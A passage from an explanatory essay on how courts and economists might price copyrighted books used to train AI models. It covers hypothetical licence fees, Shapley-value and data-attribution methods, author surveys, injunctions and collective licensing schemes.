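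$10 million = q × ($15 million + L)

and so

L = $10 million ÷ q − $15 million

Dividing by q corrects for the lab's hope of copying for free, which made the contract price too low. Subtracting $15 million takes out the release, which made it too high. The result depends heavily on q:

| Chance that the lab would lose | Price of the licence alone | Price per book |
|---|---|---|
| 30 per cent | $18.3 million | $367 |
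| 40 per cent | $10 million | $200 |
| 50 per cent | $5 million | $100 |
| 60 per cent | $1.7 million | $33 |

At 40 per cent the two corrections cancel, and the contract price is right. An expert for the publisher would argue that the lab had expected to win, and an expert for the lab would argue that it had feared losing. Each side would argue the reverse about fair use itself. Neither company is likely to have written its estimate into the contract, and using 60 per cent instead of 30 changes the price elevenfold.

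The table also leaves out publicity. If $2 million of the $10 million paid for the right to announce the deal, $8 million remains. At a 40 per cent chance, that gives a licence price of $5 million, which halves the price per book to $100.

Contracts without a release are easier to use, because the only correction for legal doubt is to divide by q, which always raises the price. If the HarperCollins deal included no release, and both sides put q, the lab's chance of losing, at 40 per cent, the $5,000 becomes $12,500. That price would suit an author whose book resembles the ones Microsoft chose. Applied to Anthropic's 7 million pirated books, it comes to $87.5 billion, which is even less plausible than the $35 billion at the original price. To correct for the way Microsoft chose its books, an expert would also need to know how much less the other books were worth to Microsoft.

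## The view that each work's share is almost nothing

Most signed deals cover large collections, such as a publisher's older books or a newspaper's archive, but an author who sues over one novel has to show what that novel was worth to the lab. The labs argue that a model's value comes from computing power, engineering and billions of documents, so a court that apportions that value properly should award a trivial royalty for any single work.

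Meta took this view in *Kadrey*. Its *Reply in Support of Its Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) cites a declaration by its expert Lyle Ungar and calls one book's contribution to a model "infinitesimally small and negligible". Meta concluded that no market for such books could form, which helped its fair use defence. But that conclusion doesn't follow, because works with little individual value can be licensed in bulk. Freepik sold images for a few cents each under one contract that covered tens of millions of them. Meta's evidence better supports the argument that a licence would have been cheap.

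### A small share of a large sum

An 80,000-word novel is roughly 107,000 tokens. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, so one novel made up about seven billionths of the training text. According to Judge Chhabria's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), Meta expects generative AI to bring in between $460 billion and $1.4 trillion over ten years. A share of that revenue proportional to the novel's part of the training text is about $3,300 to $10,000.

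No court would award this sum, because the forecast is of revenue rather than profit, later models will train on more text than Llama 3 did, and the calculation ignores what Meta's chips and engineers contribute. If a tenth of the revenue were attributed to the text, the novel's share would be $330 to $1,000. Counting tokens can't show whether a tenth is the right figure, so the labs' argument depends heavily on how much of a model's value comes from text.

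The labs point to their spending, most of which goes on computing and staff. Nikhil Kandpal and Colin Raffel (2025) replied in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*. They estimated that paying people to write the training text of 64 language models from scratch, even at low wages, would have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the models. This is a good measure of the work that went into the text, but it is a poor guide to a licence fee because the writers had already done the work for other reasons, and a lab would have trained on less text rather than commission trillions of words.

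### The 0.06 per cent figure

An expert witness for Meta also said that a single book changed the model's performance "by less than 0.06 percent on industry standard benchmarks" and called this "a meaningless change no different from noise", according to *Meta AI Books* (2025), a blog post that relays a *Vanity Fair* article. A test like this compares the scores of models trained with and without the book.

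The quoted passage doesn't name the benchmarks or give the size of the noise, and the figure means little without the noise. One benchmark Meta used for Llama is BoolQ, a set of 15,942 yes/no questions. Researchers normally test on 3,270 of them, so a change of 0.06 percentage points is two questions. For a model that gets 80 per cent of them right, the statistical error is about 0.7 points, more than ten times as large. Two training runs on identical text also give slightly different scores if they start from different random settings. Lucas Beyer, an AI researcher, criticised the public discussion of the 0.06 figure partly for ignoring this variation. The computer scientist Nick Vincent agrees in his newsletter, Data Leverage, and adds that the size of the model and the length of training matter too.

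A test this noisy would probably miss the contribution of even an unusually useful book. That doesn't help the average author much, though, because the average book must have contributed far less than Meta's figure of 0.06 per cent. Meta's early training data included Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books. If each had improved Llama by 0.06 per cent and the gains simply added up, the total would have been nearly 12,000 per cent.

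Duplicates are a more serious problem for Meta. Chhabria found that Meta had downloaded at least 666 copies of books by the thirteen plaintiffs. If an experimenter deletes one copy of a book and others stay in the training set, the score won't change, however important the book is. Parts of popular books also remain in quotations, reviews and plot summaries on the web.

### Two encyclopaedias and some medical journals

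Leave-one-out value is how much worse a model becomes when one item or group of items is removed from its training data. This measure can be very misleading when sources overlap.

Suppose Ada and Ben each own an encyclopaedia covering much the same facts, and Carla owns a set of medical journals. A lab can train on public-domain text for free. Adding either encyclopaedia, or both, raises the lab's yearly revenue by the same $60 million. The journals add $40 million whatever else the lab has, so all three works together add $100 million.

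The lab loses nothing if it drops either Ada's or Ben's encyclopaedia, because it still has the other. Each therefore has a leave-one-out value of zero, although dropping both would cost the lab $60 million. Royalties based on leave-one-out value would pay Carla up to $40 million and Ada and Ben nothing.

The Shapley value is a contributor's average added value over every order in which the contributors could join. Three owners can join in six orders (amounts in millions of dollars):

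| Order of joining | Ada adds | Ben adds | Carla adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada, Ben, Carla | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Ada, Carla, Ben | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Ben, Ada, Carla | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| Ben, Carla, Ada | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| Carla, Ada, Ben | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Carla, Ben, Ada | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| Average | 30 | 30 | 40 |

Whichever encyclopaedia is added first gets credit for the $60 million, and each is added first half the time. The averages add up to the full $100 million. Lloyd Shapley, who devised the measure in 1953, proved that it is the only rule under which the shares add up to the total, equal contributors get equal shares, an owner who adds nothing gets nothing, and an owner's shares from two separate products add up to the share from both together.

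In the bargaining formula, the leave-one-out value is M, the most the lab would pay Ada if it already had Ben's encyclopaedia. But the lab has Ben's only because it copied it without permission too. In patent cases, the next-best alternative normally has to be non-infringing. By that standard, the lab can't cite Ben's encyclopaedia against Ada, and hers is worth $60 million. Ben could make the same argument in his own lawsuit, and the two awards might then total $120 million, twice the $60 million gain. The Shapley value avoids both this double payment and the leave-one-out value of zero.

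An award of $30 million would give Ada a fair share of the gain, but she probably couldn't have negotiated that much on her own. A lab that needs only one encyclopaedia would make the two owners compete and pay one of them a little more than the least it would accept.

### A royalty scheme built on Shapley values

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, proposed paying copyright owners by Shapley value each time a customer pays for something a model produces. The lab first trains a version of the model on every combination of the owners' data. For a given output x, such as a picture, it then works out how likely each version would have been to produce the same thing. The value of a group of owners S is

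v(S) = log [ p_S(x) ÷ p_∅(x) ]

where p_S(x) is the probability of x from the version trained with the group's data, and p_∅(x) is the probability from a version trained on public-domain data alone. With logarithms to base 2, a group whose data makes the picture eight times as likely has a value of 3. An owner's Shapley value φ is the average amount that the owner adds to v over all the orders of joining, and owner i's share of the royalty is

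φᵢ ÷ (φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ)

with any negative value set to zero.

Someone still has to decide how much of the customer's money goes into the royalty. Wang and colleagues suggest that the lab could choose the proportion itself, or that the scheme could treat the lab as one more contributor, without whom nobody's data earns anything. In the encyclopaedia example, the second method gives the lab $60 million, Carla $20 million, and Ada and Ben $10 million each. The lab's 60 per cent comes from the assumption that only this lab can train the model, not from any measurement of its chips or engineers. If a rival could train one just as good, the labs' combined share would fall.

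In one test of the scheme, the researchers trained an image model on the works of Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt, and the largest share went to the painter whose style the output most resembled. In another, a small language model produced text like a medical abstract. The owner of medical abstracts earned the most and the owner of full medical papers also did well, while a collection of European Parliament proceedings had a negative value.

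A third test is less reassuring. The model had to draw logos for Coca-Cola and DHL, but the owners in the test were Sprite, Starbucks, Vodafone and Google. The four received nearly equal shares, which the researchers count as a success because no brand was favoured. But the formula pays out the whole royalty however small the contributions are, so the four would divide all of it for a logo that none of them had much to do with.

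The paper concedes that owners could also cheat. If Ada entered a second copy of her encyclopaedia under another name, the scheme would count three interchangeable encyclopaedias worth $20 million each. Ada would collect $40 million and Ben $20 million.

### Tracing an answer back to its sources

Retraining a model on every combination of owners' data quickly becomes impractical as the number of owners grows. With four owners it takes 16 versions of the model, and with twenty it takes more than a million. Meta used about 31 million hours of chip time to train the largest Llama 3.1 model once. Wang and colleagues expect their scheme to work best with a handful of large owners, and accept that the shares of very small ones would be tiny and unreliable. Other researchers have looked for ways to estimate contributions without retraining, in a field called data attribution.

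Influence functions, an older statistical tool, estimate how a model's answer would change if one document had counted slightly more in training. Researchers at Anthropic applied them in 2023 to models with up to 52 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, but first narrowed down the documents with a keyword search. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for LLM Pretraining* (2024), by Tyler Chang and colleagues at Google DeepMind, dropped that step and searched all 160 billion tokens of training text for a model with 8 billion parameters. Its method was the best at finding documents that had changed the model's answers, but ordinary text search was better at finding documents that stated the relevant fact. If royalties followed influence, a writer whose page states a fact might earn less than one whose page doesn't mention it.

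OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, is much faster, taking a few seconds to search trillions of tokens for passages that match a model's answer word for word. A jury would easily understand a match, but a match doesn't show that the model learned the phrase from that document, since common phrases appear in thousands of documents.

*Data Shapley in One Training Run*, by Jiachen Wang and colleagues, presents a way to estimate Shapley values while a model trains. At each small step of training, the method estimates how much each document in use improved the model's performance on a chosen test text, and it adds up these estimates over the run. The fastest version adds almost nothing to training time. The researchers also found that a document could keep a high value for text that paraphrased it and shared few of its words. An author whose sentences never appear in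 a model's answers may therefore still have contributed to them. But a lab has to choose the test text and run the method during training, so pricing the works used in a finished model would mean training it again.

These estimates are all hard to check because the only direct test is to remove documents, retrain the model and compare the results. Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom introduced a method called MAGIC in 2025 and noted that earlier methods' estimates often agreed only weakly with that test. MAGIC agrees with it almost perfectly on fairly small models, but must work backwards through the whole training run for each answer it explains.

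An expert could reasonably use methods like these to divide a fixed sum between a news company and an academic publisher. They are less useful for a single novel, because retraining can't confirm an effect that is far smaller than the difference between two training runs on the same data.

### Removing whole categories

Experiments that add or remove a whole category of text, including some that Meta ran, show much larger effects. According to dev.ua (2025), citing the court documents, adding science, technology and fiction books to the training data improved Llama's results on BoolQ by 4.5 per cent, and adding fiction alone improved them by 6 per cent. On SIQA, a test of reasoning about social situations, the gain was 5.5 per cent.

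These results are consistent with the 0.06 per cent figure, since a gain of 5 per cent spread over hundreds of thousands of books averages far less than 0.06 per cent per book. But fiction alone did better than fiction with other books, which is odd. Either the science and technology books made the model slightly worse at BoolQ, or the noise in the experiment was at least 1.5 points. An expert can't find the value of the science books by subtraction in either case.

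Books also seem to be worth more than their share of the text. Web pages from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive, made up about two-thirds of the training data for the first two Llama models, and books made up less than 5 per cent of the first model's. According to Chhabria's order, books are especially good training material because they are well written and keep a consistent style over a long text, which helps a model handle long inputs. An 80,000-word novel may therefore be worth more than 80,000 words of web pages, so the earlier estimate of seven billionths is probably too low for books.

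Other researchers have also found that books in general improve models, but results for fiction differ. Shayne Longpre and colleagues, in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), removed one type of text at a time from a large public dataset and trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on the rest. Removing web text or books reduced performance the most. A Norwegian team, in *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (2024), compared models trained with and without copyrighted books and newspapers, partly to inform a possible scheme for paying authors. Books and newspapers both tended to improve performance in Norwegian, but fiction seemed to reduce it. A royalty based on Meta's BoolQ test would favour novelists, while one based on the Norwegian tests would pay them nothing.

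The experiments used different languages, mixes of other text and tests, so both results could be right. The larger difficulty is that none of them measured how much of a lab's revenue depends on the abilities that books improve. A court would need to know that, because customers don't pay for a higher BoolQ score.

### What a model knows about one book

A benchmark of general ability may miss what a model has learned about a particular book. Stella Jia and Abhishek Nagaraj tested for such knowledge in *Cloze Encounters* (2025). They took passages from 12,916 books, removed a character's name from each, and asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google for the missing name. Only some of the books were in Books3.

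Models might do better on books in Books3 simply because those books are better known. To separate the effect of inclusion from that of popularity, Jia and Nagaraj used the fact that a book's chance of being in Books3 depended on the year it came out. Inclusion made the models significantly more accurate, though the effect varied between models. It was larger for less popular books.

Overlap between sources can explain that last result. A model can learn the names in a famous novel from fan sites and reviews, so one more pirated copy adds little, but for an obscure novel the pirated copy may be the only source. By this measure, the leave-one-out value is highest for the authors labs have the least reason to approach for a licence.

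Famous books rank higher on a different measure, the amount of text that a model can reproduce. Understanding AI's *Meta's Llama 3.1 can recall 42 percent of the first Harry Potter* describes a study in which the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 had memorised 42 per cent of the first Harry Potter book but only 0.13 per cent of *Sandman Slim* by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff against Meta.

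Neither measure is a price. In CRA's *Copyright in the age of AI* (2026), a podcast from an economic consultancy, Nagaraj stresses that training, memorisation, reproduction and market substitution are separate things. A model may contain more information about *Sandman Slim* because Meta copied it, but that information earns Meta money only if customers want it. An obscure book could therefore have a measurable effect on a model and still be worth very little to the lab.

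### How many owners to count together

All these measurements depend on how much data the experimenter removes at once. In the encyclopaedia example, the leave-one-out value of Ada's data is zero, but the same measure gives $60 million for Ada's and Ben's data together and $100 million for all three owners' data.

In Data Leverage, Vincent's main objection to Meta's figure is that 0.06 per cent is relevant only if every author bargains alone. At the other extreme, if everyone who ever wrote anything acted as one, a model's entire performance would depend on them. He considers both cases unrealistic. Technical methods can measure the contribution of any group a researcher chooses, but in his view they can't determine which group is right for a market or a lawsuit. That depends on how well the people who made the data can organise and bargain together. He would measure whole industries, groups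 of firms and single firms, but probably not individual books or people.

The authors suing Meta made a similar argument in a footnote to their *Plaintiffs’ Summary Judgment Reply and Opposition to Meta Summary Judgment*, saying that the low value of one book is irrelevant because the market sells collective licences. Meta's conduct supports them, since it negotiated with publishers rather than individual novelists.

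Vincent is right that no experiment can determine which group to use, and the hypothetical negotiation doesn't determine it either. The negotiation has one owner and one user, and if the owner is a lone novelist, the price will usually be close to zero. A court could imagine the whole class of plaintiffs bargaining together, but lawyers and procedural rules define a class, so it may be very different from a group that would have formed to sell licences, as the eligibility rules in *Bartz* show.

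Authors also had no collective licensing body when Meta was looking for books, so a court that lets them bargain as a group has to imagine the institution as well as the bargain. The authors can reply that the method already assumes that an unwilling owner would sell, and that groups would have formed if labs had been unable to copy for free. Padilla and Prasad's point about enforcement supports the second reply, because owners gain little by organising while users can take the work anyway. But it doesn't show how large the groups would have been.

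### Products with thousands of patents

Patent courts have priced small parts of complex products. Thousands of patents may cover parts of the technical standard that a Wi-Fi chip has to follow. A company called Innovatio owned some of these patents and demanded money from hotels, coffee shops and other businesses that used Wi-Fi. The companies that made the equipment stepped in, and in 2013 Judge James Holderman set a reasonable royalty in *In re Innovatio*.

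Innovatio wanted a percentage of the price of finished products, which came to between about $3 and $37 a device. Holderman started from the chip, which sold for an average of $14.85, and treated the $1.80 of profit in that price as the most that all the patents together could earn. About 3,000 patents were essential to the standard. Research on electronics patents suggested that the top tenth hold 84 per cent of the value, and he placed Innovatio's 19 patents in that tenth. He divided 84 per cent of $1.80 among the 300 patents in the top tenth and multiplied by 19, which gave 9.56 cents a chip.

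He did not ask how well a chip would work without Innovatio's patents, and the answer would have been useless. A device that leaves out any essential part of the standard can't connect, so each of the 3,000 patents has a leave-one-out value equal to the whole benefit of Wi-Fi. For training data, the same measure errs the other way and values each book at zero, because removing any one book changes nothing. Courts refuse to give the owner of an essential patent the value of the entire standard. By the same reasoning, a model working just as well without one novel is a weak reason to pay its author nothing.

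Holderman's method, which patent lawyers call top-down, suits training data better. A court would first decide how much of a lab's profit to assign to the data as a whole, then divide that sum, giving more weight to the better sources. The Norwegian and Meta experiments could help set the weights for books, news and web pages, and Shapley estimates could help divide the money among large owners.

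The total would be much harder to find. Holderman used a maker's ordinary profit on an ordinary chip, but many labs were making losses when they copied the books, so a court that looked only at that year's profit would have nothing to divide. Holderman also had an estimate of how many patents were essential, whereas the labs keep most of the contents of their training sets secret. A novelist would first have to use the lawsuit to find out how much other text was in the training set.

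## The view that an imagined bargain cannot replace consent

A court that divides a lab's profit among the books in a training set assumes that the books were for sale, but many writers say theirs were not. *Australian Authors' Sentiment on Generative AI* (Liang, Barrington and colleagues, 2025) quotes the novelist Laura Jean McKay, who compared a request to license her work for training to "being asked to sign our own death warrant". The Scholarly Kitchen's *Who Controls Knowledge in the Age of AI* (2025) quotes an author who asked MIT Press why anyone would want to turn books into "an abstracted mess of training data".

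The hypothetical negotiation assumes a willing owner. If McKay sued a lab and won a hypothetical licence fee, the court would base the fee on what a willing seller would have charged for her novel, even though she would not have sold it. On this view, the award measures the wrong loss, because she would never have collected a fee. She lost the power to refuse, and a larger fee would not restore it.

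### Property rules and liability rules

The usual terms for this objection come from Calabresi and Melamed's *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972). Under a property rule, anyone who wants something must buy it from its holder at a price the holder accepts. Under a liability rule, anyone may take or destroy it by paying a value set by a court or another public body, even if the holder would have asked for more. Both rules can apply to the same house. A neighbour who wants it has to persuade the owner to sell, but a government building a road can take it and pay what an official says it is worth.

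Copyright normally works as a property rule, so a novelist can turn down a film studio for any reason or none. If the studio makes the film anyway and a court orders it to pay what a licence would have cost, it gets the film at a price the court set. The hypothetical licence turns the property rule into a liability rule after the fact, at a time the studio chose.

Calabresi and Melamed considered a similar question, why the law doesn't simply charge a robber the value of what he stole. They answered that a court's valuation is only an approximation, so the robber's willingness to pay it doesn't show that the thing is worth more to him than to its owner. They also thought that robbers who paid only this value could turn any property rule into a liability rule at will, so the law has to add an "undefinable kicker" to what the robber owes.

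A reasonable royalty includes no extra sum to deter people from taking work without consent, but US law can add one separately. For wilful infringement, judges can triple patent damages, and statutory copyright damages can reach $150,000 a work. The objection is therefore strongest for owners who can claim only a licence fee, such as photographers and forum users who never registered their work.

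There is also a serious case for liability rules. Calabresi and Melamed imagined a tract of land that 1,000 people own in equal parcels, each worth $8,000 to its owner. The residents of a nearby town would pay $10 million in total to make it a park, so a sale at any price between $8 million and $10 million would benefit everyone. But if enough owners hold out for a bigger share of the gain, the total price passes $10 million and the sale fails. If an official values the parcels instead, owners can't block the park by holding out.

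Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey made a related argument about training data in 2021, claiming that with so many works involved, enforcing copyright would mean that "no one will get the benefit of this new use". Charlesworth, a former general counsel of the US Copyright Office, quotes this claim in *Generative AI's Illusory Case for Fair Use* and rejects the conclusion that labs may copy at will. The comparison with the park is also weaker than it looks, because a lab can leave out the authors who refuse. A model missing forty novels works about as well as before, while forty houses left in the middle of a park would spoil it.

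The remaining justification is the cost of finding and dealing with millions of owners. Calabresi and Melamed observed that a driver can't negotiate with the people he might run over because he doesn't know who they are, whereas a thief knows what he is going to take and from whom, so he could have made an offer. A lab that crawls billions of web pages is more like the driver. But Meta had already opened talks with book publishers when it turned to the pirate libraries, so it can't easily use the same excuse for their books.

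### How many creators would refuse

Liang and colleagues surveyed 419 members of the Australian Society of Authors, mostly writers, in November and December 2024. Some 79 per cent said they would not allow AI companies to train on their existing works, with or without compensation, and 77 per cent said the same about future works. Of those who would allow it for existing works, 76 per cent, or at most about 67 people, expected money, and half of these wanted at least $1,000 a work. The $2,500 that HarperCollins offered its authors would have satisfied more than half of the people who expected money but, if the survey answers are taken at face value, none of the 79 per cent who refused.

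These members volunteered for a survey on a subject that angers many of them, and the 79 per cent never had to turn down a specific sum. Some would probably accept $50,000. But few books are worth that much to a lab, so for pricing purposes an author who insists on $50,000 is close to one who would never sell.

British survey results depend heavily on the question asked. The University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* describes an early 2025 survey of 258 published novelists and 74 agents, editors and other publishing professionals. If the government let labs train on everything except the work of authors who opted out, 93 per cent of the novelists said they would probably or definitely opt out. Yet 48 per cent of the novelists chose collective licensing, through a union or society, for AI licences. Of all 332 respondents, 86 per cent wanted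 labs to ask first and pay.

The largest survey found more support for licensing, though most of the writers want to be asked first. Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Authors Weigh In on AI Licensing in New Survey* reports the answers of 13,574 members of the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society, which distributes fees to British writers. Authors were not necessarily against training if they had given permission (91 per cent) and received fair pay (96 per cent), and about 81 per cent would welcome a collective licence. The society would run such a licence or benefit from one, but the results are hard to dismiss because the sample is more than thirty times the size of the Australian one.

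Their answer would also depend on the terms. In the Authors Guild's *AG AI Survey Reveals Authors Overwhelmingly Want Consent and Compensation*, 78 per cent of respondents would not license their work if the AI company could not block certain prompts, such as requests to imitate the author. Only 8 per cent thought a one-time fee would be enough, while 35 per cent preferred a yearly fee for as long as the model is in use. A hypothetical licence covers whatever the lab did, without the limits these authors would have insisted on, and courts usually award the fee as a single sum.

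The UK government asked a different question, about what the law should be. Its consultation ran from December 2024 to February 2025 and drew a little over 11,500 responses. UK government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the preferences of the 10,112 people and organisations that used the online form:

| Option | Support |
|---|---|
| Require licences in all cases | 88 per cent |
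| Leave the law as it is | 7 per cent |
| Let labs train unless owners opt out (the government's preference) | 3 per cent |
| Let labs train on everything | 0.5 per cent |

The 88 per cent does not measure public opinion, because more than 3,000 responses used templates supplied by campaigning organisations and creators were far more likely to reply than anyone else. People who want licences in all cases want a property rule, under which they could sell, so the figure does not show a refusal to license either. The government has since stopped describing the opt-out as its preferred approach, according to Osborne Clarke's *Opted out* (2026).

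Website owners' behaviour looks quite unlike what authors say. EU law lets labs mine web pages unless the rightholder has objected in a form that machines can read. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, crawled 3.4 million websites in five countries in October 2026 and found that the share with an objection ranged from 0.70 per cent in Germany to 3.82 per cent in the Czech Republic. A lab could cite these figures as evidence that hardly anyone minds.

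Website settings are poor evidence of what owners want, because the owners often didn't choose them. In the Czech Republic, 78 per cent of the objections came from settings that platforms and hosting companies, mainly the online-shop service Shoptet, had switched on by default. Depending on the company, 60 to 95 per cent of sites kept the default objection, whereas at most 2.1 per cent of owners switched one on where they had to do it themselves. Lawenda adds that a site's owner often doesn't hold the copyright in what the site publishes. A novelist whose book a lab took from a pirate library had no website setting to change.

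Most large news publishers, which have staff to consider such questions, do object. *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that 79 per cent of nearly 100 leading British and American news sites blocked at least one training crawler in January 2026. But Harry Clarkson-Bennett of the *Telegraph* explained that publishers block the crawlers because AI companies "are not willing to pay". A hypothetical negotiation can represent that bargaining position fairly well, but it can't represent McKay's.

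### When the seller is not the writer

Some writers had no chance to refuse because their publisher licensed their work. Taylor & Francis, the academic publisher that owns Routledge, licensed its authors' writing to Microsoft in 2024. The Bookseller's *Academic authors shocked after Taylor & Francis sells access to their research* reports that academics complained the publisher did not tell them, gave them no way to opt out and paid them nothing extra. The company replied that it was protecting authors' right to royalties under their contracts. In TAA's *Routledge Sells Out Authors to AI* (2024), a post for an association of academic authors, one academic author wrote, "I would never have agreed to this usage".

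Forum users had even less say. Reddit told investors in 2024 that it had signed data-licensing contracts worth at least $203 million over two to three years, according to 404 Media's *Reddit*. When Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, made a deal with OpenAI, some users tried to delete or alter their old answers in protest. ITPro's *Stack Overflow hailed its OpenAI partnership as a boon for developers* reports that the site suspended some of them.

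These sales make it unclear whose minimum price the imagined bargain should use. Suppose a specialist book would add $200 to a lab's revenue. Its publisher, which sells a few copies a year and expects to lose no sales, would license it for as little as $10. Its author would want at least $1,000. With equal bargaining power, the publisher and the lab would settle at $105, halfway between $10 and $200. The author and the lab would not make a deal.

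Legally, the seller is whoever owned the right when the copying began. Academics often sign their copyright over to the publisher, so the court would use the publisher's $10, and the author would get whatever share of the $105 her contract provides. That is consistent, but the price then reflects the consent of a company that had little reason to withhold it. In trade publishing, authors often kept the training rights, as Meta found when it tried to buy them, and a court would then have to imagine the reluctant author as the seller.

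Reddit's users still own the copyright in their posts, so when a lab copies a post without a deal, the user could in principle be the seller in the imagined bargain. But refusing would have done the user little good, because the lab could have bought the same post from Reddit for a fraction of a cent a year and would not have paid the user much more. The user gave up the power to refuse by accepting Reddit's terms, probably years before anyone was training a chatbot.

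### What defenders of the method reply

Patent courts have long awarded royalties to owners who never meant to license anyone. U.S. Plywood, for example, wanted to keep its rivals out and still received a royalty. In *Oracle v. SAP*, the Ninth Circuit took the same position on copyright owners who refuse to license. Defenders of the method, like Judge Leval in *On Davis*, treat the imagined bargain as a tool for measuring value, not as evidence of whether the real owner agreed.

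They add that refusal raises the price. An owner's policy against licensing is one of the Georgia-Pacific factors and counts in the owner's favour, but only up to a point, because the royalty can't exceed what the user would have paid. Copyright courts are stricter, since *On Davis* limits the fee to fair market value. Calabresi and Melamed described the same difficulty with land. If a man says his plot is worth $12,000 to him, the sale of identical plots for $10,000 does not show that he is lying. He may be attached to it, but officials pay him only the $10,000.

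A third reply, the most persuasive, is that an owner who would have refused is worse off with nothing than with a fee, and the lab has the work either way. Some writers who object strongly to training seem to accept this. Draft2Digital, which distributes self-published books, says labs that trained on unlicensed books should either agree on payment with the owners or scrap their models and start again with licensed work. Others think a fee excuses the copying. Jenkins suspects the *Bartz* settlement may be "simply the cost of doing business" for Anthropic.

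The reply works well for copying that is over, because no court can undo it. It works less well if the lab is still using the work, since a judge may be able to stop that use.

### Injunctions and destruction

A US judge can issue an injunction, an order to stop infringing, and can also order the destruction of infringing copies as part of a final judgment (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Deletion Is Not Infringement*, 2025). An injunction restores the property rule, because the infringer then has to buy permission or stop using the work.

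Owners who win a lawsuit don't automatically get an injunction. In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), the Supreme Court held that a patent owner must show an irreparable injury that money can't adequately compensate, and that judges must also weigh the hardship to each side and the public interest. It noted that it had treated copyright the same way. Five years earlier, in *New York Times v. Tasini*, the Court ruled for freelance journalists whose articles newspapers had sold to electronic databases without asking them, but added that an injunction need not follow. When a judge refuses an injunction, the infringer can usually continue the use and pay for it, so the liability rule applies to future use as well.

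Judge Lee refused to grant the music publishers an early injunction against Anthropic. Farella Braun + Martel's *Injunctive Relief Is Not Yet a Viable Remedy for Copyright Infringement Claims* concludes from this ruling that plaintiffs have to show harm from training itself, not only from a model's output, and explain why money would not repair it. Evidence of a busy licensing market helps owners show that they lost a fee, but it also suggests that a fee would compensate them. A writer who has always refused to license has a better argument for an injunction but will find it harder to prove a price.

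German judges have been more willing to issue bans. On 31 July 2026 the Munich court that had ruled against OpenAI over song lyrics ruled against the music generator Suno in a case about six songs. Conventus Law reports that the court prohibited Suno from copying the songs for training in the United States, keeping memorised copies in its model in Germany, offering the model to the public and producing output that reproduces the songs. It applied US law to the American training and rejected fair use. Suno faces a penalty of up to €250,000 for each breach, according to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty*, though GEMA must put up €150,000 in security for each of the four prohibitions to enforce them before the judgment is final. GEMA exists to sell licences, so it will presumably use the ruling to get a better price, but the ban still lets it decide whether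 to sell.

Copyright cases over AI training have so far led to the destruction of copies but not of models. The *Bartz* settlement requires Anthropic to destroy its pirated files, but Tech Law Forum points out that this does not affect what Claude has already learned from them. The *New York Times* asked in its 2023 complaint for the destruction of OpenAI's models as well, and Judge Stein has not ruled on that request. There is a precedent outside copyright from 2021, when the Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete the face-recognition models it had built from customers' pictures without proper consent.

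Wilf-Townsend (2025), a law professor, accepts that deleting models deters wrongdoing but argues that it can be a grossly disproportionate penalty, because it applies however little the illicit data contributed to training. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took 31 million hours of chip time to train, which would cost $62 million to repeat at $2 an hour. An author with a deletion order over one novel could demand nearly that much to waive it, even though leaving her book out at the start would have made little difference to Meta. This is hold-up, and it would give the author far more bargaining power than her right to refuse did.

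A court could avoid most of this problem by awarding a fee for existing models and requiring the author's permission only for later ones. Labs replace their models often, and leaving a book out of the next training set costs very little if the lab knows which files contain it. An author who would have refused at any price would still be paid for past use she never wanted to allow, but she could refuse future use.

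## The view that rates should be set for everyone at once

An author who can refuse future training can also sell permission for it, so a lab that respected every author's choice might have to negotiate with millions of people. Some economists and lawmakers think neither private bargaining nor lawsuits can handle that many owners. They want one body to set a rate, or a short list of rates, for every lab and every owner.

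The main argument for setting rates for everyone at once is that it costs less than signing people individually. Gans (2026), in *Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, starts from the position that labs train on too much material for owners and labs to negotiate at all. In the earlier example, it cost a lab $200 to sign each of five million people. If a collecting body enrolled the same people once, at $20 each, and sold the licence to ten labs, each lab's cost would fall to $2 per person.

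Radio already uses rates set for everyone at once. A station plays hundreds of songs a day, and each may belong to several writers, performers and companies. Copyright Clearance Center's *Collective Management Bridging Copyright History and the AI Future* (2026) describes how collecting bodies pool these rights, monitor what users play or copy, and share out the money under set rules. The Center is itself a collecting body that sells licences for text.

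A common rate would also give a start-up the same terms as Google. ProMarket's *Content Licensing Agreements Will Concentrate Markets Without Standardized Access* (2025) argues that without non-discriminatory access, both AI companies and publishers will consolidate. A common rate could also pay anyone whose work a lab used, whereas the *Bartz* settlement paid nothing to authors who had registered late, and most signed deals go to companies with large archives.

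### What happens to an owner who does nothing

Collective schemes differ mostly in how they treat owners who never respond.

| Licence | An owner who does nothing is | Can the owner refuse? | Who sets the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary collective licence | Outside | Yes, by not joining | The collecting body and the user |
| Extended collective licence | Inside | Yes, by opting out | The collecting body and the user |
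| Statutory licence | Inside | No | A public authority |

A voluntary collective licence covers only the works of people who have joined. Extended collective licensing began in Sweden in the early 1960s, according to Queen Mary University of London's *Extended Collective Licensing for AI Training* (2024). It addressed the "outsider problem", in which users had agreements with authors' organisations but kept using works by people who belonged to none. The law extended the agreements to those outsiders. Statutory licences go furthest. In the US, for example, any band may record its own version of a released song if it pays the songwriter a fixed rate.

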